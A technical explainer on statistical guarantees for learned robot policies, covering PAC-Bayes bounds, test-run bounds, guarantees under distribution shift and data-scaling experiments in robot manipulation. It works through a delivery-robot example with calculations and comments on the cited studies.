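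The third experiment used a real drone, the 75-gram Parrot Swing, but trained its policies in 1,000 simulated environments. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights through a netted area with cylindrical obstacles. By the standard binomial calculation, we can be 95% confident from these flights only that the success rate is above about 72%. The drone had no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured, so the flights did not test how the policy handles real sensor errors.

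In the simulated experiments, the researchers either wrote the program that generated the environments or picked objects at random from a database, so training and test environments came from one distribution by design. The results show how close the limit comes to the true failure rate when that assumption holds, but not how often it holds for robots in use.

### What an average guarantee leaves open

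Suppose the delivery company has a guarantee that its robot's average failure rate is at most 9.6%, and construction barriers block 5% of runs. The guarantee would still be correct if the robot failed at every barrier and in 4.8% of all other runs, because its average failure rate would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.048 = 0.0956, or 9.56%. In general, if a situation has probability s, a 9.6% limit on the average failure rate limits the rate within that situation to 9.6%/s. This is 19.2% for a situation that makes up half of all runs, but it reaches 100%, and so restricts nothing, once the situation makes up 9.6% of runs or less.

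The confidence level applies to the random draw of the training set. If many companies each drew their own set and calculated a 99% limit, at most about one in 100 would get a limit below the true average failure rate. The limit can still hold when a training set happens to include no barriers. If barriers affect one trip in 1,000, failing at every barrier raises the average failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

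A company can get a guarantee for one situation by applying the same theorem to only the training environments that contain it. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 training environments contain barriers, and the policy it picks from 50 candidates passes all 500. The tighter version then limits the failure rate at barriers to 2.4%. With ten barrier environments and no failures, the limit is 65%. The company has to name the situation before looking at the results, and if it wants limits for several situations to hold simultaneously, it has to divide δ among them. It cannot get a guarantee for a situation that nobody has thought of or that the training set lacks.

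The guarantee also applies only to an average over the policies in the posterior. If a company draws one policy and installs it on every robot, that policy may perform worse than the average. Majumdar and colleagues suggest later research on guarantees for a single fixed policy, because safety-critical uses may require them.

### How low the limit can go

Guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes a lot of data even in the best possible case, where the policies never fail in training and the posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence is zero. The tighter version then limits the failure rate to about ln(2√N/δ)/N. With 10,000 environments and 99% confidence, this limit is 9.9/10,000, or about 0.1%, while the simple version gives 2.2%. To lower the tighter limit to one failure in a million runs, the company would need about 13.5 million training environments.

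Here the posterior equals the prior, so the policies were already perfect before training. With 10,000 environments, choosing one policy out of 50 raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.14%. For a large neural network, the KL divergence can be much greater, because training may move the weights far from the prior.

### Priors from synthetic environments

A good prior lowers the penalty because the posterior can stay close to it. *PAC-Bayes Control* used simple priors, such as equal probabilities for all 50 candidates. An earlier remedy constructs the prior from part of the data, which leaves fewer environments for calculating the bound. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) instead construct the prior from synthetic environments.

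They generate 50 synthetic data sets, each with 50 environments, and train one policy on each data set. They then run all 50 policies in the training environments drawn from the deployment distribution and choose the posterior over policies that minimises the bound. Because the prior gives the 50 policies equal probabilities, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior cannot exceed ln 50, even though each policy is a neural network with thousands of weights. The guarantee holds even if the synthetic environments don't resemble the real ones, because the bound uses only results from the real ones. If the synthetic environments are too different, though, all 50 policies will do badly and the bound will be high.

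Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that flies through a tunnel with 23 obstacles. They used a prior from synthetic tunnels with 30 obstacles. With 980 training environments, the limit on the average cost was 20.9%, compared with 29.8% for the method that splits the data. With 4,480, the limits were 16.8% and 21.5%. The true cost was also lower, at about 14% instead of 18% to 20%. More crowded synthetic tunnels generally gave stronger guarantees, so the best prior did not come from the tunnels that most closely matched the test conditions.

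Agarwal and colleagues interpret the limit of 16.8% as success in at least 83.2% of environments, but their cost function doesn't support this. The cost is the share of a full run's 12 manoeuvres that the drone does not complete before a collision, so the limit is a guarantee about how far the drone gets on average. A drone that crashed after ten manoeuvres in every tunnel would have an average cost of 2/12, or 16.7%, which is within the limit.

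Their second test used a cost of 0 or 1, so its limit does apply to failures. A robot arm learned to grasp mugs, with hollow cylinders as the synthetic objects and 500 digital mugs as the training set. The guaranteed success rate was 94.6%, up from 93% with an earlier method on the same mugs. The paper gives δ as 0.99, which would mean 1% confidence, but presumably 99% was intended. On a physical arm, 29 of 30 grasps succeeded, but these were three attempts at each of ten mugs, so they were not independent. Even 30 independent grasps with one failure would show only that the success rate is above about 85%.

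### Tests after training

Fresh test runs give a guarantee without any prior or complexity penalty. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) collects such bounds for policies already trained by any method. For k failures in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is the highest rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. With no failures, this is the calculation behind the 3/N rule. The limit depends only on k, n and δ, not on the number of parameters in the policy.

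The bounds hold only if the runs are independent and the simulator exactly reproduces the randomness that the robot will meet. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's match is never quite exact. The same bounds also apply to repeated runs on a physical robot.

If a policy completes 10,000 new runs without failing, its failure rate is at most 0.046% at 99% confidence, about half the limit PAC-Bayes gives in its best case. Reaching one in a million takes 4.6 million runs, compared with 13.5 million for PAC-Bayes. But the new runs require environments beyond the company's training set, so PAC-Bayes is most useful when environments are scarce. In the obstacle experiment, 500 training environments produced policies about as good as 10,000 did. A team with 10,000 could therefore train on half and test on the other half. With a failure rate of 8.4% in the test half, its limit would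 be 9.4%, slightly better than the 9.6% from PAC-Bayes. With only 100 environments, four failures in 50 test runs would give a limit of 21.5%, worse than the 17.8% from PAC-Bayes.

Testing several policies and keeping the best brings the complexity penalty back. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical policies, each with its own set of test runs. The lowest of the 100 limits is low only by luck. If each limit has 95% confidence, the lowest one is correct with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%. To restore 95% confidence, the engineers must calculate each limit with an error probability of about 0.05/100. For policies without any failures, this requires about two and a half times as many runs per policy. The extra term in the formula is almost exactly ln 100, which is also what the KL divergence adds when engineers pick one policy out of 100.

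Engineers can calculate other limits for outcomes that vary by degree, such as a parcel's delay. With at least 299 runs, they can find a delay that, with 95% confidence, 99% of trips stay below. This limit doesn't show how late the remaining 1% are. Limiting the average delay over the worst 1% of trips takes at least 15,000 runs with the bound that Vincent and colleagues use, and engineers also have to know a maximum possible delay. Without that maximum, a delay too rare to appear in the sample could be long enough to make any limit wrong. The worst 1% of trips also include different kinds of failure, so their average delay doesn't give the failure rate in any one situation.

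Tests on physical robots usually involve far fewer runs, commonly fewer than 50 according to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024). The paper recommends an established but seldom-used statistical bound that is tighter than the standard one. This bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the limit, which makes the confidence exactly the chosen level. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the standard bound guarantees a success rate of at least 86.1% with 95% confidence, and the tighter one guarantees 89.1% if the random number is 0.5. But two teams with identical results will get different guarantees, and if the random number exceeds 0.95, the guaranteed success rate is 100%. The method is still valid in the long run, because such errors count toward the permitted 5%, but a 100% guarantee would be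 hard to defend in a safety report on one robot.

The same paper names two common practices that invalidate these bounds: testing until enough runs have succeeded, and testing while conditions change, for instance as the light fades at sunset. It advises engineers to write down, before the first test, the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

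In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply PAC-Bayes theory to a more modern method, diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions in several steps. They add a PAC-Bayes penalty to the usual training objective and report higher success rates on simulated manipulation tasks, especially with few demonstrations.

This result supports using the penalty in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot won't fail. The bound applies to the network's error in predicting the noise in recorded actions, and a robot can still drop an object when that error is small. Yeganegi and colleagues also scale down the KL divergence, by a factor of 10,000 in one experiment, although the theorem requires the full amount. They test the network with the posterior's average weights, whereas the theorem applies to weights drawn from the posterior.

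The basic theorem often does not apply to reinforcement learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that typical problems have neither the bounded costs nor the i.i.d. data the theorem requires. Each state depends on the one before, so the steps of a run are not independent examples. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that allows for this dependence through the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until a system's state hardly depends on where it started. They report meaningful guarantees for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm, on several simulated control tasks. Their bound deals with dependence between steps, which is a different problem from a change in the streets where a delivery robot works.

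*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines an upper bound on the average cost with neural controllers that are stable by design. Stability is useful because it doesn't depend on the training sample the way average cost does. But a stable controller could still drive a robot into a barrier that its sensors had missed.

Independence remains a problem for data from real robots because their measurements are correlated in time. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that can reduce this correlation by planning a robot's movements so that the share of time it spends in each area matches a target distribution. Someone still has to choose the target, and Sun and colleagues list the question of where it should come from as one of the field's open challenges.

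## Guarantees when the distribution changes

The i.i.d. guarantees no longer apply once the robot works in a different mix of environments from the one it was trained on. Researchers have extended them to changed distributions, but each extension needs an assumption about how the distribution can change.

### Why some assumption is necessary

Suppose the delivery company's training set contains no construction barriers, and two possible worlds differ only at barriers. In one, workers dig up the right side of the pavement and leave a passage on the left, while in the other the sides are reversed. The barrier hides the hole, so the robot's cameras receive the same images in both worlds. The training data are also the same, so any training method produces the same policy in both.

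If this policy steers left at a barrier with probability q, it fails with probability 1−q in the world where the passage is on the left, and with probability q in the world where the passage is on the right. These probabilities add up to 1, so the conditional failure rate at barriers is at least 50% in one of the worlds. Stopping at every barrier avoids the hole, but the parcel never arrives. Neither a larger network nor ten times as much data without barriers helps.

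The i.i.d. theorem avoids this problem because a situation missing from a large random sample is probably rare in deployment too, so it adds little to the average failure rate. If deployment can differ from training, barriers may be common. The policy might still cope with them, as learned policies often do with new situations, but the training data alone can't guarantee that it will.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlabeled recordings from the new environment aren't enough to calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there. Even someone who knows the training distribution completely and knows how often every input occurs in deployment still needs an assumption that determines the right answers there.

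Suppose a detector reports a person whenever an image contains a dark upright shape. People appear in 20% of the training images. The shape appears in 80% of the images with a person and 20% of those without one, so the detector is wrong 20% of the time. In a new district, the share of images with the shape rises from 32% to 50%. If the district has more people, who look the same as before (label shift), the error rate stays at 20%. If the shape is more common, but images with and without it are as likely as before to contain a person (covariate shift), the error rate rises to 28%. The images fit both explanations. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that no single method estimates accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

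A representation is the summary of an input on which a network bases its predictions. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that any representation that is useful in one new domain does worse in infinitely many other domains than always predicting the same answer. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects more impossibility theorems of this sort.

### Known probability ratios

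If the company knows how much more or less often each environment occurs in deployment than in training, it can reweight its training results. It multiplies the loss from each run by the environment's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Suppose barriers block 5% of training runs and 10% of deployment runs, and the two sets of runs are otherwise the same. Each training run with a barrier gets a weight of 2, and every other training run gets 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If the robot fails in 40% of barrier runs and 2% of other runs, its average failure rate in training is 3.9%. The weighted average is 5.8%, which matches its failure rate in deployment.

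The method requires overlap, meaning that every environment possible in deployment must also have been possible in training. If the company collected data only in daylight, the ratio for a night trip has zero in the denominator, and no weighting of daytime runs can replace the missing night runs.

The company can check part of this assumption with data. It can estimate some ratios from order times, weather records and maps, and a single order after dark shows that daylight-only data lack overlap. But ratios for broad situations are sufficient only if the environments within each situation stay the same. If barriers in the new district are twice as wide, the estimated failure rate may be wrong even though the weight of 2 is right.

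Large ratios also weaken the guarantee. If rental scooters appear in 0.1% of training runs and 5% of deployment runs, each scooter run gets a weight of 50. A training set of 1,000 runs contains about one such run, which counts as fifty. Weighted costs can be as high as 50 instead of 1, so the PAC-Bayes penalty is 50 times as large. With 10,000 environments, the penalty for picking one of 50 policies is 2.6 percentage points without shift and 5.3 points if the largest ratio is 2. If the largest ratio is 50, the penalty exceeds 100 points, which makes the limit useless.

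### A limit on KL divergence

Companies rarely know these ratios. They could instead assume that the KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution is at most some number B. The distributions within this limit form an ambiguity set, and a robust guarantee has to hold for all of them. Majumdar and colleagues extend their PAC-Bayes bound to cover such a set.

Let r be an environment's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. The KL divergence is the average of ln r over deployment. The derivation has three steps:

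1. The average of e^C over the training distribution, where C is the cost of a run, is at least the average of e^C/r over deployment. Dividing by r converts deployment probabilities back into training probabilities.
2. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of the training average is therefore at least the average of C − ln r over deployment, which is the deployment cost minus the KL divergence. Rearranging gives the Donsker–Varadhan inequality: the deployment cost is at most B plus the logarithm of the training average of e^C.
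3. Engineers can't observe that training average, only the results in N environments. But the basic PAC-Bayes theorem works for any cost between 0 and 1, and (e^C − 1)/(e − 1) is such a cost. Applying the theorem to it gives an upper limit on the training average of e^C.

For costs of 0 or 1, the rescaled cost in step 3 equals C itself, and the result simplifies to:

C_deploy(P) ≤ B + ln(1 + (e−1)U)

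U is the ordinary limit, which is C_train(P) plus the penalty. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training set, the inequality holds for every deployment distribution in the ambiguity set. If U is 6% and B is 0.0819, the robust limit is 18.0%.

This formula is convenient but loose. With B = 0, meaning the distribution hasn't changed, it raises a limit of 6% to 9.8%. Majumdar and colleagues therefore use a tighter calculation for their final figures. They first calculate an upper limit, C_D, on the failure rate in the training distribution, as in the ordinary method. They then find the largest C_deploy for which kl(C_deploy‖C_D) is at most B. This works because sorting environments into failures and successes can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

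Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, criticise the penalty for the shift because it is a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The simplified formula supports their criticism, since its right-hand side always rises with U. The posterior that minimises the ordinary limit therefore also minimises the robust one, whatever the value of B. For costs of 0 or 1, minimising the robust limit shows how much a shift could raise the cost, but it doesn't produce a policy that handles shifts any better than minimising the ordinary limit does.

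### A test with larger obstacles

Majumdar and colleagues tested the robust bound on their simulated wheeled robot. All the cylinders in an environment had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. They made small radii more likely in training but drew radii uniformly from the whole range for deployment. The average radius was therefore 0.11 metres larger in deployment, or 41% of the robot's radius. Because nothing else changed, they could calculate the KL divergence directly and set B to 0.0819.

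| Training environments | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust limit on the failure rate in deployment | 27.6% | 23.8% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Estimated true failure rate in deployment | 8.1% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary limit after training on the deployment distribution | 17.0% | 13.8% | 11.0% | 9.6% |

The upper bound on the failure rate was correct every time, but with 10,000 environments it was still more than twice the true rate. More data would not have closed most of this gap, because the bound must hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set. Ordinary policies in the experiment failed in about 5.5% of training environments, and a deployment distribution within the same KL limit could make exactly those environments 16.8% of the total. The bound for such a policy could therefore never fall below 16.8%. The actual change, to larger obstacles, was much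 milder than the worst one allowed.

Policies trained on the deployment distribution also failed about 8% of the time, so training on smaller obstacles did no measurable harm here. Majumdar and colleagues changed one number in a simulator and knew both distributions exactly, but a company with a robot on real streets would have to assume a value for B.

### What the limit allows

The number 0.0819 has no obvious practical meaning, but it limits how common a situation can become in deployment. If a situation makes up a share s of the training distribution, its share of deployment can rise to the largest q for which kl(q‖s) is at most 0.0819.

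| Share of the training distribution | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted share of deployment | 24% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0 |

A bound on KL divergence can allow a one-in-a-million situation to become 10,000 times as common, but it rules out any situation with zero training probability, because the divergence would be infinite if that situation appeared.

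The guarantee therefore covers situations that the training set misses by chance. If barriers make up 0.1% of the training distribution, 500 training environments have a 61% chance of containing none. The guarantee still holds if barriers then make up 3.2% of deployment, as long as other changes don't push the total divergence above the limit. It doesn't hold for any delivery after dark if the company collected data only in daylight.

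Adding a few night trips to the training data makes the divergence finite but may still leave it large. If 1% of training runs and 30% of deployment runs take place at night, the divergence is at least 0.78. For a policy that fails in 5.5% of training environments, the limit on the failure rate in deployment would then be about 50%. If 20% of training runs were at night, this mismatch would contribute only 0.03 to the divergence. Including situations that never occur in deployment also adds little to the divergence. For example, barriers that make up 5% of training and never occur in deployment contribute 0.05.

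Deployment data can show that B is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough. The increase in scooters from 0.1% to 5% implies a divergence of at least 0.15, which exceeds 0.0819. But if the company counts scooters, barriers and night trips and finds no change, a feature it didn't count may still have changed.

### A limit on Wasserstein distance

The type-1 Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move between environments to turn one distribution into the other. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) interprets a limit ρ on this distance as a transportation budget.

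Unlike KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance can be small even when deployment includes environments that were impossible in training. In the obstacle experiment, it is 0.11 metres if we measure the distance between two environments by the difference in obstacle radius. If a few cylinders in deployment had a radius of 1.2 metres, just outside the training range, the KL divergence would be infinite, but the Wasserstein distance would hardly change.

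To turn the distance into a guarantee, engineers need a number L such that the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance. The costs of two paired environments then differ by at most L times the distance between the environments. Averaged over all pairs, the difference is at most Lρ, so the average deployment cost is at most the average training cost plus Lρ.

Herceg and Antunes add this term to a PAC-Bayes bound. Since L depends on the controller, minimising their bound, unlike minimising the KL version, favours controllers whose cost is less sensitive to disturbances. Their bound also allows costs without a fixed maximum, as long as very high costs are unlikely enough. They calculate L for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted combination of the current state and action, plus a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Their formulas don't cover a delivery robot that steers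 with a neural network and a camera.

A cost of 0 or 1 is also a problem because it jumps when a slightly wider obstacle turns a near miss into a collision, so no finite L exists. Engineers can replace it with a smoother cost that equals 1 at a collision and falls steadily to 0 at half a metre of clearance. Because the smoother cost is never lower than the collision cost, a limit on its average also limits the collision rate. If the robot kept to the same path, the smoother cost would change by at most 2 per metre of obstacle radius, so the shift in the experiment would add at most 22 percentage points to that limit. But the policy can also make the cost jump. For example, it might pass an obstacle on the left, but pass a slightly wider one on the right and hit a wall.

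The measure of distance also has to reflect what makes the task hard. If engineers compare camera images pixel by pixel, the same street looks very different by day and by night, although the best route may not change. Barrier tape alters only a few pixels but closes the pavement, so L would have to be very large under this measure. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls the choice of which shifts to treat as plausible the central question. Its example is moving a pick-and-place policy to another robot arm with slightly different dynamics, where a small distance is easier to justify.

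A limit on the average distance lets a few environments change a great deal. With a budget of 0.11 metres, 1% of the probability could move by 11 metres. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any of the probability can move. The paper assumes the true distribution lies within a known radius. As with B, deployment samples can show that a radius is too small, but they can't rule out a distant situation too rare to have appeared.

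### The worst case over a list

A company can list situations and limit the failure rate in each, instead of measuring the distance between distributions. If the failure rate is at most 1.2% in every listed situation, the overall rate is at most 1.2% for any mix of them, because an average can't exceed its largest component. For example, if barriers are on the list, they could go from appearing in one run in 1,000 to every run, and the guarantee would still hold.

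Suppose the list has 20 situations, and the robot completes 500 new runs in each without a failure. If the company divides a 5% error probability equally among the situations, the upper limit on the failure rate in each is about 1.2%. The whole test takes 10,000 runs. Waiting for 500 occurrences of a situation that comes up in one trip in 1,000 would take about 500,000 trips, so the company would have to set up that situation deliberately.

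The guarantee over the list depends on the worst situation. If the robot fails at 30% of barriers, the guaranteed limit on its failure rate cannot be below 30%, even if barriers are extremely rare. The runs in each situation must also resemble those in deployment, because results from five hundred narrow barriers don't help much in predicting how often the robot will fail at wide ones.

Checking for new trips that fit none of the categories can show that the list is incomplete. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study the same worst-case objective for a set of places or conditions, such as hospitals with different patients. They note that if the data cover only part of the set, finding the best policy for the whole set is impossible without further assumptions.

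### Causal relations that stay fixed

Saengkyongam and colleagues further assume that some relations between causes and outcomes stay the same everywhere. A delivery robot's stopping distance, for example, depends on the slope and on how slippery the pavement is. The robot can measure the slope but can't see slipperiness directly. In the training city, dark pavement is usually wet and slippery, so the policy learns to slow down on dark surfaces and speed up on pale ones. In another city, dark pavement is new asphalt with good grip and pale pavement is icy stone, so the policy speeds up on ice. A policy that uses only the slope avoids this mistake, because a given slope has the same effect in both cities.

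Their example has a hidden variable U and two observed variables. The first, X¹, equals γU plus noise, and the second is unrelated to U. The agent receives +U for one action and −U for the other, plus an amount that depends on the second observed variable. In training γ is 1, so a positive X¹ suggests that U is positive, and the agent learns to choose the action that gives +U when X¹ is positive. In deployment γ is −1, and the same rule picks the wrong action more often than the right one. If U and the noise follow standard normal distributions, choosing the action by the sign of X¹ gains an average of 0.56 per decision in training and loses 0.56 in deployment.

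An invariant policy uses only variables whose relation to the reward doesn't change between places. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, in every place in the set, the best invariant policy does at least as well as any policy that always takes the same action. Under stronger conditions, it also has the best worst-case reward of all policies. One of these conditions is that there are places where the misleading variables carry no information about the hidden ones. Without such places, ignoring the colour of the pavement may discard useful information. If the observed variables explain every change in reward between places, engineers can pool all the data and train on every variable.

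The theorems compare policies with one another, so they don't guarantee any particular failure rate. They also concern a single choice from a finite list of actions, whereas a robot makes a long series of decisions that affect one another. Saengkyongam and colleagues apply the method to dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, using the patient's continent as a rough indicator of genetic differences.

The training data can be used to test whether a relation stayed the same across the training places, but the method assumes that it will also hold in new places. If the company collected data in two cities where dark pavement was always wet, pavement colour would pass the test too. The training places therefore need to differ in ways that break such misleading relations. The theory also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of observed variables must be possible in every place.

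### Planning when other people behave differently

A robot that moves among people has to predict where they will go, and its predictions can get worse when their behaviour changes. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety guarantee for this case. It uses conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set a bound that a new error will stay below with a chosen probability.

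Each past run's score is its largest scaled prediction error over all times and all moving agents. For 90% confidence, the margin is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. The robot then plans a path that stays outside the margin around each predicted position. If it can always find such a path, the probability of a collision during the whole run is at most 10%.

Rahaman and colleagues deal with changed behaviour in two ways, assuming the robot can measure a quantity that accounts for much of the change, such as traffic density or visibility. First, they train a diffusion model on runs with different values of this quantity, and it generates synthetic scores for the value the robot currently measures. Second, they widen the margin to allow for a remaining distance r between the synthetic and true scores. With the ∞-Wasserstein distance, no score moves by more than r, so the margin grows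 by r.

Total variation, another measure of distribution shift, allows a certain share of runs to change by any amount. If up to 5% of runs can change, the robot's margin must be roughly the 95th percentile of the old scores to keep 90% confidence. If up to 10% can change, no finite margin is certain to keep that confidence.

Using scores makes the problem easier because the distance is between distributions of a single number instead of whole environments. But the guarantee still holds only if r is at least as large as the true distance, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions, or calculate a limit from the diffusion model's errors on held-out data. If they have no data for the new conditions, they combine data from the most similar known ones, which assumes that behaviour changes gradually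 with the measured quantity.

The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten sets of conditions. The positions the obstacles headed for across the corridor shifted progressively from one set to the next. The diffusion model was trained on five sets and had not seen the other five. With the wider margin, the robot met the 90% target in all ten and almost never collided. When it planned only once, at the start, it collided often with margins based on a single fixed data set, and sometimes with synthetic scores without the extra margin. Replanning during the run prevented many collisions even when the margins were too small.

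Four of the five new conditions lay between conditions the diffusion model had learned, so the experiment mainly tested interpolation. Planning took less than half a second per step with 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores, but the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second, so it is unclear whether the method could replan at every step in real time. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work. Such shifts are common on pavements, where pedestrians often step aside for a robot or stop to look at it.

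### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Changes it permits | What it excludes | What data can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known probability ratios, with overlap | Any change in frequency whose ratio is known | Environments with zero training probability | Frequencies of recorded features, but not unrecorded differences within a situation |
| KL divergence of at most B | Unknown changes in frequency, up to the limit | Environments with zero training probability, and larger changes | Deployment counts can show that B is too small, but can't confirm it |
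| Wasserstein distance of at most ρ | New environments, within the transport budget | Larger shifts, and costs that jump | Samples can show that ρ is too small. Engineers must justify the distance measure and L separately |
| Worst case over a list | Any mix of the listed situations | Unlisted situations, and changes within a listed one | The failure rate in each situation, and whether new trips fit the list |
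| Fixed causal relations | Changes in all other relations | Changes in the relations assumed fixed, and values impossible in training | Whether the relations held across the training places, but not whether they hold in new ones |
| Robust conformal planning | Changes that follow a measured quantity, plus a distance r in the scores | Larger changes in the scores, reactions to the robot, and cases with no safe path | Prediction errors in conditions with data. For new conditions, r depends on similar known ones |

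## Experiments that change the training environments

In an experiment, researchers can change the training distribution, which a theorem takes as given. They train the same kind of policy on different sets of environments and compare the results on the same tests. This can show how much a policy improves with more training environments and how much worse it performs when some situations are scarce or missing.

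### More environments or more demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how a robot arm's performance in new places depends on the number of places in its training data. In one of the two main tasks, the arm pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. The researchers recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which a person can carry from place to place without a robot.

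For each task, they recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment-object pairs, using all or some of the demonstrations, and tested every policy in eight new environments with new objects. Testers gave each step up to three points, then scaled the total so that a perfect run scored 1. To limit bias, they compared several policies from identical starting positions and chose at random which to run next. The project used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 runs on real robots.

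The gap between the average score and 1 roughly followed a power law, Y = βX^α, where Y is the gap, X is the number of training pairs, and β and α are fitted constants. Since α is negative, each doubling of X shrinks the gap by the same factor. Separate experiments that varied only the objects or only the environments also produced power laws, and new environments were harder for the policies than new objects. The score on new objects was above 0.8 with eight training objects and above 0.9 with 32.

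More demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With 16 environments and 64 objects, the score stopped improving after about 800 of the 6,400 demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, it levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair. The researchers therefore recommend recording in as many environments as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each. Following this advice, four people collected the data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of runs in new environments.

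The researchers also used the fitted curve for the mouse task to predict that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 environment-object pairs, 37 times as many as they had. The curve is fitted to only six points and assumes that the gap to a perfect score would shrink to zero with enough data. They recognise that some error may remain however many environments the training set contains, but six points are too few to estimate how much. If the remaining gap were more than 0.01, no number of pairs would be enough.

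They left the prediction for others to check. *RoboPocket* (2026) later repeated the mouse task to test a phone-based data collection system, but it used only 32 environments and 47 object pairs, too few to check the prediction.

Even with an average score of 0.99, the failure rate could differ from 1%. The mouse task has two steps and a maximum of six points, so 100 runs with that average lose six points in total. One run could have scored zero, or six runs could each have lost one point.

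### Larger experiments since 2024

Simulation makes it practical to train in a thousand environments. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) trained policies to stack cups in 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds with different objects, layouts and backgrounds. The total stayed at 1,000 demonstrations, so the average fell from 100 per world to one. Success in 100 unseen scenes still rose steadily with the number of worlds. When the researchers instead added demonstrations to a fixed set of worlds, success levelled off, as it had in the 2024 experiments.

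Policies need far more training environments to handle some kinds of variation than others. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised success under changed camera angles from 27% to 43%, or about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase. If this trend continued, 90% success would require several billion environments. With 10,000 environments, increasing the number of altered versions of each training state from five to 20 raised success from 38% to 48%.

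The exact shape of these curves is uncertain. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies that receive a box drawn around the target object, tested each on 16 new objects with 30 runs per object, and fitted four kinds of curve to the results. All four showed steady improvement with diminishing gains, but curves that agree within the measured range can differ greatly far beyond it.

Much larger collections of real data now exist. Generalist AI describes training on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). But the number of hours doesn't measure how many different environments the data cover. *Physical AI* finds that controlled studies of scaling are still rare, and that they have not established exponents that hold across tasks or a dependable link between a policy's training loss and its success in use. The 2024 researchers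 also found that a policy's error in predicting recorded actions often didn't match its performance on the robot.

Two papers give reasons to doubt that scale alone will be enough. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) argues that successful policies often interpolate between training examples instead of generalising meaningfully. It adds that people are so skilled with their hands that their demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible actions. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a policy can cope with many new objects and places while the manipulation data still limits its physical precision.

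### Why the average curve doesn't describe a rare situation

A power law for the average failure rate places almost no limit on the failure rate in a particular rare situation. Suppose a policy succeeds in every situation in its training set and fails in all others, so its average failure rate equals the unseen mass. If the probability of the i-th most common situation is proportional to 1/i², the expected unseen mass with N training environments is about 0.69/√N, which is a power law. It is about 12% with 32 environments and 2% with 1,191.

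Suppose a situation has a probability of one in 10,000, and the policy fails in it every time until the training set contains an example. The chance that the training set contains no example is 99.7% with 32 environments and 89% with 1,191. The expected failure rate in this situation has therefore fallen by only about a tenth, while the average failure rate has fallen by a factor of six.

Real policies can succeed in situations they weren't trained on, and they can also need more than one example of a situation before they succeed in it. The conditional failure rate may therefore fall faster or more slowly than in this calculation, and the average alone can't show which.

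Testing in only a few environments can also miss rare situations. A situation that occurs in 1% of environments has a 92% chance of being absent from all eight test environments in the 2024 experiments. Even when a situation is present, five runs per environment reveal little about it. The water-pouring policy succeeded in 85.0% of its 40 test runs, with a standard deviation of 19.4 percentage points between environments. These figures mean that either one environment had three failures and three others had one each, or three environments had two each, so the success rate in the worst environment was 40% or 60%. But if all eight had been equally hard, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the results don't show whether the policy had a real weakness in the worst one.

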